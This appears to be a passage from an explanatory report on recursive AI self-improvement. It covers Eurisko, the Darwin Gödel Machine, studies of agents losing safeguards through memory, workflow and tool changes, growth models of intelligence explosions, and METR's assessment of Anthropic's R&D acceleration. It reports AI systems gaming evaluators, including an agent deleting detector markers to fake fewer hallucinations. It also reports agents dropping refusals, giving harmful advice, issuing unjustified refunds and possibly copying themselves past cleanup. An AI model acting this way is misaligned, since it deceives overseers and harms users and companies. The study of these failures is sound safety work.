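Lenat found such tricks hard to prevent, because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually put a small part of the code out of their reach. Another heuristic caused Eurisko to start deleting every heuristic that the machine had written, but the deletions stopped early because that heuristic was one of the first deleted.

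Neither of these accidents had any effect outside the program, but they show that a system can exploit its evaluator without understanding it. Eurisko tried many changes and kept the ones with high scores, and one of those happened to get its score by exploiting the evaluator.

A recent experiment, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), used a much stronger system. It adapted Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a theoretical design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system, so the experiment used tests instead. It started with one simple coding agent that had two tools and ran on a frozen model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive of earlier versions. That agent studied its own test results, proposed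 a new feature and wrote it into its own code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. On a second benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. The model's weights stayed the same, so all of the gain came from the scaffold.

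Zhang and colleagues also tried using the system to reduce *hallucination*, in which a model makes things up, such as the result of a test it never ran. At least one agent improved its score by removing the markers that the detector relied on, without fixing the problem.

They found no evidence of malicious behaviour in the agents, all of which ran in isolated environments with strict time limits. The agents also couldn't change how the archive worked or how the system chose which version to build on. Some other systems have fewer such restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites Hyperagents and Gödel Agent as systems that can edit the modification procedure itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

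### Losing safeguards by accident

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence that self-modification can remove safeguards. They looked for *misevolution*, their word for harmful changes that nobody intended, in agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or *workflow* (the sequence of steps an agent follows).

In one test, a coding agent worked through software problems for three rounds and wrote itself notes on which strategies had worked. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with and without the notes. In another, an automatic search spent 20 rounds improving an agent's workflow for ordinary programming tasks. In both cases, the agents became much more willing to do harm:

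| What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The improved workflow appeared harmless. It produced three answers and combined them into a final one, tending to favour the most detailed. When somebody asked for malicious software, the most detailed answer was often the most harmful.

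Memory also led agents to act harmfully when nobody had asked them to. Shao and colleagues gave agents records of past cases and the ratings they had received, then presented a new case. In one test, a medical agent whose records showed high ratings for reassurance told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Leading models acted against the interests of the user or the company in more than 60% of cases when they had this kind of memory, and in none when they did not.

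To study tool reuse, the researchers tested eight models on 25 pairs of tasks, in which an agent could write a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks had an unsafe result. That figure includes flaws that a model might have written into its code even without reusing a tool, so reuse doesn't explain all of it.

Agents that changed their own weights lost safeguards too. Models that trained on problems they had written themselves became less safe even when the training data contained nothing harmful. One agent that learned to operate a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided fake websites designed to steal passwords.

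Later work has looked more closely at memory. Gong and colleagues cite EAL-Bench, which links agents' unauthorised actions to false memories of having permission, and TAME, which studies how memory goes wrong when one part of a system does the work and another judges it.

Shao and colleagues' experiments don't show that weak agents are the most vulnerable. The experiments used some of the strongest models of 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in the test with rated memories, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did best. In the tool test, every model had an unsafe rate between 56% and 76%. Tětek and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to expect trouble from poor reasoning, but these agents mostly failed because the process that changed them rewarded success at the task and didn't include safety in the score.

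The tests also measured what agents were willing to do under controlled conditions. An agent that agrees to write harmful code has lost a safeguard, but the damage depends on who asks, how good the code is and where it runs.

### A thousand small chances

Even if each update is very unlikely to remove a safeguard, many updates together can be likely to. Suppose an update has a 0.1% chance of doing so and updates are independent of each other. Each one leaves the safeguard in place with probability 0.999, so the chance that at least one of 1,000 updates removes it is

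$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

If a check catches nine out of ten such losses before the update takes effect, the chance per update falls to 0.01%, and the total becomes

$$1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 10\%$$

This is a big improvement, but it doesn't last if the updates continue. After 10,000 updates, the chance is back at 63% even with the check. A system that updates itself once a day would take 27 years to make that many updates, while one that updates every minute would take a week.

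The calculation doesn't depend on how capable the system is. It does depend on the updates being independent, and in practice they often aren't.

Safeguards can weaken gradually as a system modifies itself. When Shao and colleagues tested self-training models every ten steps over 200 steps, safety declined bit by bit, and no single update accounted for the decline. A check that compares each version only with the one before could miss this. If every update lowered an agent's refusal rate by a tenth of a percentage point, an ordinary test could not distinguish any single drop from noise, but after 500 updates the rate would be 50 points lower. To detect the decline, testers would have to compare each version with the original.

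Memory can also fail suddenly. In another test, a customer service agent behaved well for about 50 rounds, then gave a customer an unjustified refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it had started to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings, and its safety collapsed. The first accident made later ones much more likely, so a constant chance of an accident per update would have described the risk poorly.

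Selection can also make the loss of safeguards more frequent. Suppose an agent produces 20 candidate changes per round and accepts the one that scores best, and each candidate has a 0.1% chance of removing a safeguard. If the safeguard slows the agent down, a candidate without it may score best. In the worst case, such a candidate is accepted whenever one appears, so the chance of losing the safeguard is about 2% per round. The cumulative chance reaches 63% after only 50 accepted updates, since the agent has by then tried 1,000 candidates.

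A second check may not help much if it misses the same losses as the first. If two checks each catch nine in ten losses and make unrelated mistakes, only one loss in a hundred gets past both, and the chance of an undetected loss over 1,000 updates falls from 10% to about 1%. If both miss the same losses, the chance stays at 10%. Gong and colleagues warn that using a different verifier doesn't guarantee independence, because evaluators can share blind spots.

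Dependence between updates can also make a loss less likely. An agent that only edits its file-search tool may be unable to affect the safeguard, however many edits it makes. More generally, if harmful updates tend to cluster, the chance that any occur is lower than if they were independent and had the same average rate, though several are likely once one does occur.

The 63% is also only the chance of losing the safeguard at some point, and people can often restore it, though perhaps not fully. When Shao and colleagues gave one self-trained model extra safety training, its share of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes only as references raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, compared with 99.4% before it had any notes.

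### What keeps weak agents harmless

Weak self-modifiers usually break or stall, which is a good reason not to worry too much about most of them. Lenat won a national war-game tournament with fleets that his program Eurisko had helped design, but he regularly sorted through its results and gave himself about 60% of the credit. Zhang and colleagues found that their system did worse if it always had to build on its latest version, because one bad edit made later progress harder. Gains also tapered off quickly if the original agent made all the edits. Even the full system took about two weeks per run and was still limited by the abilities of the underlying model. These systems give little sign that a weak agent can make itself powerful, though whether improvements can keep leading to further improvements for long is a separate question.

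A self-modifying system may break itself, but this is less reassuring when the broken versions are discarded. The Darwin Gödel Machine discards any agent that no longer runs or can no longer edit code, and continues from the ones that still work. This test doesn't check for safety, so it removes harmless broken agents but keeps an agent that has lost a safeguard and can still edit code.

A weak agent that keeps working still can't do much harm through its own skill, but it can do harm that takes no skill. Suppose the customer service agent can pay out up to €50 at a time without approval. If it gives 2,000 unjustified refunds of €50 a day, the company loses €100,000 a day. The agent's access to the company's money limits the damage, so a smarter agent with a lower spending limit would cost the company less. Similarly, even simple software that never modifies itself can cause expensive failures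 if it has access to servers, power grids or other infrastructure.

A system could also get past the limit by copying itself. Everitt and colleagues describe computer viruses as very simple agents that act only to survive, and note that they can be hard to stop. A virus needs no general intelligence to spread, because other machines will run it. A self-modifying agent could become hard to stop in a similar way without planning to, if some versions happen to leave copies of themselves where nobody looks and those copies survive a clean-up. None of the experiments above produced such an agent, and it would need somewhere to run and permission to write files there.

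An agent can also gain abilities by installing tools. Even if it is too weak to write an attack, it can run one that somebody else wrote. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools for themselves. Of the six models they tested, the best refused only 7.28% of the time. A simple instruction to check for safety first raised that model's refusal rate, but only to 69%.

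A weak agent may not stay weak, because its developers can replace the model inside it. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the best agent from their experiment, the agent solved 59.5% of the software problems, compared with 19% for the original scaffold running on the same new model. The changes made with the weaker model had carried over to the stronger one. A stored workaround for a permission check can carry over just as useful tools can, and a workaround that did little harm with a weak model could do far more with a stronger one.

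## When does self-improvement start to feed itself?

A series of improvements speeds up or dies away depending on how much each gain helps find the next one and how much harder the next one is to find. A large gain can be the last if it uses up all the easy ideas, while a gain of 1% can start an acceleration if it leads to 1.1% in the next round and 1.21% in the round after that.

### The growth equation

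A common way to model this feedback, which Ord examines in detail, is the equation

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

Here $A$ is some measure of an AI system's ability, $t$ is time, and $dA/dt$ is the speed at which $A$ rises. The constant $k$ sets the overall pace, and the exponent $r$ describes how strongly the system's ability affects the speed. If $r = 0$, ability has no effect. If $r = 1$, a system with twice the ability improves twice as fast, and if $r = 2$, it improves four times as fast.

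Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the equation gives these times for the next three:

| $r$ | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | Linear |
| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | Quadratic |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | Vertical by month 41 |
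| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | Vertical by month 24 |

When $r$ is below 1, $A$ keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If $r$ is above 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, and $A$ becomes infinite at a definite date, which mathematicians call a *singularity*. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach this point. The equation can still describe the years before some limit slows the growth, just as exponential growth describes mould on bread until the bread runs out.

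### When AI does the research

To find out what $r$ might be for AI research, economists use a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

In this version, $A$ is the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research it does per unit of computing power. $L$ is the amount of research labour, and $\delta$ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent $\lambda$, which is at most 1, measures how well researchers work in parallel. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is lower, some duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$, which is above 0, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as $A$ rises.

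If a fixed number of people do all the research, $L$ is constant and $r$ is $1-\beta$, which is below 1, so progress slows. AI changes this because more efficient systems supply more research labour on the same chips. If AI does all the research and $C$ is the computing power available for it, then $L = CA$. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

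So $r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$, and growth is explosive if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$.

A fairly small difference in how quickly ideas become harder to find can determine whether growth becomes explosive or slows down. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.6. When efficiency doubles, so does the AI workforce, which makes research about 52% more productive. But ideas have also become harder to find. If $\beta$ is 0.4, this cuts the percentage growth rate by about 24%, so growth ends up about 15% faster than before the doubling, and $r$ is 1.2. If $\beta$ is 0.8, the cut is about 43%, so growth slows by 13% per doubling, and $r$ is 0.8.

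Ideas do run out, and Tadepalli (2026) gives two examples from AI in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Researchers have removed duplicated text from training data, and they have corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes produced large, fairly easy gains that can't be repeated.

The equation for $r$ contains no minimum level of intelligence, but the reasoning behind it assumes that AI can already do research as well as a person. It also assumes that many weak researchers can replace one strong researcher. Tadepalli finds this second assumption implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

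His own model divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Work on one kind can't fully replace work on the other, so the human tasks limit total research output. With his figures, even unlimited AI labour would raise output to only about six times what human researchers produce alone if AI can do half the tasks, and to about 370 times if it can do 90%.

An explosion in this model therefore requires two kinds of progress. AI has to become more efficient at the tasks it can do, and the share of tasks it can't do has to shrink fast enough. Extra efficiency can't make up for automating the remaining tasks too slowly. But the share left to humans never has to reach zero, so the loop can become self-amplifying before AI can do everything a researcher does.

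### Can more thinking replace more chips?

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and a software improvement doesn't produce any chips. Suppose each idea needs one experiment, and a laboratory has the chips for 100 experiments a week. Ten thousand AI researchers could propose 10,000 ideas a week, but the laboratory could test only 100. But better researchers might choose more promising experiments, or learn as much from experiments that need fewer chips.

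Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the *elasticity of substitution* between researchers and computing power. If it is above 1, a laboratory can largely make up for a shortage of chips with more thinking. If it is below 1, the supply of chips limits progress, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find. If ideas did get easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI.

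They got opposite answers depending on how they measured computing power. The elasticity was 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, but −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they counted the number of experiments a laboratory could run near the size of its largest models. Raw computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and laboratories spent a growing share of their money on it, as one would expect if it can replace researchers. But leading models grew so quickly that each large experiment became more expensive, and laboratories kept paying for these experiments, which suggests they had no substitute for them.

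The data don't show which of these answers is right. There were only 27 observations, one for each laboratory and year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every laboratory always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. If the true ratio was different but constant, this would matter little, but if it changed, both estimates could be wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The two figures may not count the same things, but the difference between them casts doubt on the assumed ratio. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote the later paper, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

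### A threshold with no fixed level of intelligence

The most direct answer to whether a loop needs a certain level of intelligence comes from Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. He uses a number that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is how many people each infected person goes on to infect:

$$R = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

- $a$ is the *recursive gain*, or how strongly an increase in AI research ability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got lost along the way.
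- $\chi$ is *operational closure*, the fraction of that gain, from 0 to 1, that makes it through testing, training and release into the next system.
- $\sigma$ is the rate at which further progress gets harder as ability rises.

If $R$ is above 1, a small gain leads to larger gains in later rounds. If $R$ is below 1, its effect fades.

A hypothetical laboratory has $a = 3$ and $\sigma = 2$, the values at the start of one of Burtsev's scenarios. Its AI system produces many useful ideas, but half of their value is lost because reviewers are overloaded and promising code waits for months, so $\chi = 0.5$ and $R = 0.5 \times 3 / 2 = 0.75$. The laboratory then hires reviewers and automates its tests, which raises $\chi$ to 0.8 and $R$ to $0.8 \times 3 / 2 = 1.2$. The loop is now self-amplifying, although the model is no more capable than before.

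More money or staff wouldn't necessarily have had the same effect. Burtsev follows a small extra gain, $\xi$, on top of the progress the laboratory is already making:

$$\frac{d\xi(t)}{dt} = -v\sigma\,\xi(t) + v\chi a\,\xi(t-\tau)$$

The speed of research is $v$, and $\tau$ is the loop's generation time, the delay before a gain comes back as better research. The first term on the right is the loss from harder problems, and the second is the feedback from the earlier gain. Because $v$ multiplies both terms, faster research makes the extra gain grow or fade sooner but doesn't change which happens. A laboratory can therefore make rapid progress with $R$ below the threshold of 1, or pass the threshold while its progress still looks ordinary.

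Closure is different from autonomy. A loop can have high closure even if people take part in every round, as long as they handle the AI's contributions efficiently. A fully automated system has low closure if most of its work fails the tests.

Capability still matters under Burtsev's result. Because $\chi$ can't exceed 1, $R$ can't exceed $a/\sigma$. If a weak system has $a = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$, its loop stays below the threshold however well the laboratory is organised. More capable systems will often have a larger $a$, and in Burtsev's simulations $\chi$ rises with capability too. But the level of capability at which a loop becomes self-amplifying can differ between laboratories, and it can change when a laboratory changes how it works or when laboratories share improvements. Laboratories that share improvements can cross the threshold together even if none does alone.

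*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that improvements compound only if the AI system itself has a certain capacity for self-reference, and degenerate otherwise. This claim is most plausible for a system that works alone. In a laboratory, engineers and automatic tests can catch many of the mistakes that such a system might otherwise build on, so the wider loop of improvement can continue even if the model lacks this capacity.

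### How fast the loop can go

Once $R$ is above 1, the generation time limits how fast a small gain can grow. If research is very fast compared with the delay, Burtsev finds that the growth rate approaches

$$\frac{\ln R}{\tau}$$

With $R = 1.2$ and a delay of six months, the growth rate is about 0.36 per year, so a small lead doubles in about 23 months. With a delay of two months, the rate is about 1.09 per year, and the lead doubles in under eight months. The laboratory with the shorter delay completes the loop six times a year instead of twice, so its lead grows each year by a factor of $1.2^6$, or about 3, compared with $1.2^2$, or 1.44, for the laboratory with the longer delay.

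These are upper limits. At the initial pace of research in Burtsev's scenarios, an extra gain with $R = 1.2$ would grow by only about 1.6% a year, and cutting the delay to two months would hardly change that. Someone watching the laboratory's results probably wouldn't notice that the loop had become self-amplifying.

Ord thinks that people who model intelligence explosions have neglected generation time. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, like continuously compounded interest, but new chips, models and scaffolds arrive in steps. If a system's ability increases each round by the square of its current value, then starting from 1 it reaches 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This growth is extremely fast, but every value is finite. Under the continuous version of the same rule, ability goes to infinity in the time this system needs for its first round.

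More generally, if every round of self-improvement takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so there is no singularity, however quickly the gains grow.

Ord's singularity theorem gives the exact conditions under which self-improvement in rounds takes ability to infinity by a definite date. This happens if and only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total while the gains add up to an infinite one. The gains don't have to grow from round to round, and can even shrink as long as their sum is infinite. The most important condition is that the rounds get shorter quickly enough.

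An example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, published in 1985, shows how this could happen. Suppose AI researchers take over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The researchers run on those computers, so they now work twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

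$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

If the first doubling takes 2 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4 years. But if the doublings took 2 years, then 2/2, 2/3, 2/4 and so on, there would be no date by which infinitely many had finished. Ten would take almost 6 years, a thousand about 15, and a million about 29. The times shrink towards zero in both cases, but in the second they don't shrink fast enough for the total to stay finite.

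Real generation times almost certainly can't shrink towards zero, because training a model and building a chip factory both take time. Ord therefore thinks faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity is much more likely. He finds it plausible that progress will speed up as AI shortens the loop, continue at a high but steady percentage rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off. He doesn't find this particularly reassuring, since a steady tenfold speed-up would already produce a decade of progress each year.

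### How long it lasts

A self-amplifying loop can also stop amplifying itself. In Burtsev's main model, $\sigma$ rises as a system approaches the limit of current methods, and eventually $R$ falls below 1. A scientific breakthrough could move that limit and restart the loop.

In his simulations, he placed artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broadly human-level ability, halfway to the limit and superintelligence 80% of the way there. He set the pace of research so that AGI would take 24 years without feedback, roughly in line with expert surveys.

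| Recursive gain, $a$ | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Nobody has measured $a$, and Burtsev picked the values to show different outcomes, so these results aren't forecasts. They do show that feedback can speed up progress even if $R$ never exceeds 1, or exceeds it only briefly. With $a = 0.5$, $R$ stays below 1, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than without feedback. With $a = 3$, $R$ rises only slightly above 1 and drops back well before AGI, but the progress made in that period remains.

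Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argued that the increasing difficulty of self-improvement would make an intelligence explosion very unlikely. In Bostrom's formula, recalcitrance (the effort each gain takes) might grow along with intelligence. A system twice as intelligent may then put in twice the effort, but if each gain also requires twice as much, it improves no faster than before.

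To test whether this is likely, Benthall looked at prediction, which he considered part of intelligence in every field. A system can make its calculations more accurate until they are perfect, and faster until it reaches the limits of its hardware. But it can't improve the assumptions it starts from without data about the world. For example, if nobody has tried a new drug, a system can't learn how patients respond to it by rewriting its own code. Benthall concluded that worries about AI should focus more on who controls data and hardware.

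Readers who discussed the paper on a forum page, also titled *Don’t Fear the Reaper*, objected that Benthall had shown only that self-improvement must stop somewhere, and that a limit far above human intelligence would offer little protection. One reader noted that for his argument to hold, recalcitrance would have to rise at least in proportion to intelligence over the range that matters, and that Benthall had given little evidence for this. The same reader added that an AI system with internet access would have far more data than it could process in a reasonable time. Benthall himself wrote that his argument was not decisive.

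His point about data is strongest for fields such as medicine, where learning something new requires slow interaction with the real world. It is weaker for much of AI research, because a computer can test within minutes whether a program runs faster. A loop could therefore feed itself in some kinds of work and stall in others, so it matters what kind of ability the equations describe.

### What is growing?

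The value of $r$ depends on how one measures $A$. In the earlier chess example, progress was exponential on the scale of odds and linear on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic, so $r$ is 1 on the first scale and 0 on the second. Ord shows that this choice doesn't affect whether there is a singularity, because if a number goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. But the choice often affects whether progress counts as faster than exponential.

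Some measures can even go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. A system that gets 99% of its tasks right fails once in 100 tasks on average, and one that gets 99.99% right fails once in 10,000. If the system becomes perfect, the average number of tasks between failures is infinite, but it has only become fully reliable at one kind of task. Ord thinks METR's time horizon, a widely used measure based on the length of task a model can complete, has a similar weakness.

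In the AI research version of the equation, $A$ measures efficiency, so the explosion is in the supply of AI labour. Burtsev measures how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks becomes. Neither quantity measures general intelligence.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between *narrow* capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, and *broad* capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to feed itself. AI could keep getting better at making training cheaper while making little progress in work where success is hard to check. If AI research sped up, AI wouldn't necessarily improve faster at persuasion or military strategy, though skills such as programming are useful for both research and hacking.

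Acceleration can also be brief. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage eventually needs no computing power, training as a whole will still need half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of progress a "growth spurt". While it lasts, it can look like the start of an explosion. Ord warns that measurements over a limited period can't show which one is happening, because slow growth can speed up later and fast growth can slow down.

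### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues give a condition that researchers can compare with data. It uses *elasticities*, which measure by what percentage one thing changes when another rises by 1%. The loop feeds itself if a 1% rise in the efficiency of AI algorithms leads, through all the routes by which it helps later research, to a rise of more than 1% in the speed of further improvement. In the simple growth equation, that elasticity is $r$. With some simplifying assumptions, the condition becomes

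$$\text{return to research} \times \text{research gain from capability} \times \text{capability gain from efficiency} > 1$$

One estimate of the *return to research* comes from comparing how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. At that return, when efficiency doubles, research effort must also double to keep progress at the same pace.

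They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests. The relationship between training compute and ECI scores gives the third factor a value of about 6.5, so doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 ECI points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to make research about twice as productive, which is roughly 15% per point, since $1/6.5 \approx 0.15$.

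There is almost no direct evidence on how much research productivity rises per point, but Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold. At 15% per point, the staff would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues also think the reported gain is very likely too high, and they conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration.

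That conclusion could easily change. The 9% is an average over the whole period, and each point has probably become more valuable as models have taken on more of the research. The threshold is just as uncertain. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5 to 10 times a year, depending partly on what they include. All else equal, the threshold is about 18% if the true figure is 2.5 and about 7% if it is 10, in which case the feedback was already strong enough. The threshold would also be higher if research effort has been growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. They suspect it has, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

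Tadepalli asks a different question, whether the loop would eventually sustain itself if recent trends continued with no growth in chips or staff. He also finds that the biggest unknown is how quickly AI becomes more efficient. In his model, the loop sustains itself only if the values for capability and efficiency are both above 1. His best estimate is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a plausible range from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations, which varied the uncertain values. It occurred in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

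The 49% is probably too high if laboratories can't replace large experiments with more thinking, because Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and for training new models.

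## How fast is AI now speeding up its own development, and what limits have been set?

Most estimates of this feedback rely on public data and staff surveys, because the best evidence is inside the companies. In autumn 2026, METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, examined some of this internal evidence at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

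### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they reviewed internal data and held about 15 interviews, with effort equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

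The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it could see at Anthropic. The list includes test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient training had become, staff numbers, training compute, internal surveys, spending on AI agents and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive. METR reached its own conclusions but relied on Anthropic for its material, and two Anthropic researchers collected data for METR and did some of the analysis.

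In return for this access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR had written about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the cuts and whether its findings depended on the missing material, which they did. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a defence of the cuts by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

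### Two years of progress in one

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

The 95% confidence interval for this number, from 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the scatter in the data under one method of analysis. Other reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Drawing also on the evidence that Anthropic removed, METR judges overall that the true figure is around 2 but could easily be nearer 1.3 or 3, a view held by most but not all of the team.

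The result also depends on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. In September, the system card (the technical report released with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to thezvi. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 therefore partly reflects which models are counted. Thezvi thinks the acceleration is real but concedes that, with public models alone, one could see a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived and otherwise no change of pace.

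If METR includes models from all developers, the speed-up falls to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores indicated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. If the first is true, the index overstates the speed-up, because some of the recent gains happened earlier than it shows.

A new way of training models can speed up AI progress even if people do all the research behind it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several growth curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and Epoch AI attributes it to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer.

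The AECI also mostly covers well-specified tasks, whose answers are easy to check. METR might be overestimating the speed-up if models have improved less at messier work, or if Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. METR might be underestimating the speed-up if growth has picked up again very recently, and it saw some signs of this. The index has also sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

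### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

More computing power is the most obvious alternative explanation, but it could explain the steeper line only if compute had started growing faster. METR is confident that training compute didn't. Anthropic was already using more compute every year, so the old pace includes that growth. If training compute grew fourfold a year both before and after October 2025, for example, it would add the same amount to the index each year and couldn't make the line steeper.

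Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR considered other possible causes of the acceleration. A burst of hiring, a new supply of data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but none of them explains why it has lasted. A single breakthrough, for example, would raise scores once, and they would then continue to rise at the old rate.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and for a smaller share in late 2025, when other factors probably played a large part. On the simplest reading, if progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR reached the 80% figure by judgement, mainly by ruling out other causes. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it, so outsiders have much less to check than they do for the 1.9 figure.

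Some of the remaining evidence comes from informal polls of Anthropic's staff. Those who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gives these polls very little weight, because people answered them quickly and one person's gain doesn't translate into an equal gain for the company. For example, a programmer who finishes the code in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the experiment.

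METR had raised similar doubts about survey evidence that pointed the other way. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument left out the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before it could do all of it.

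METR then found something close to that possibility. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, although there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. According to McCandlish's summary of METR's findings, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. By the definitions used earlier, this is recursive self-improvement with people still in the loop.

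The 80% has also met a serious challenge. METR's argument rules out faster growth in *training* compute, but not in the compute that laboratories use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong reason to buy more of this research compute, so that they can test their extra ideas. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

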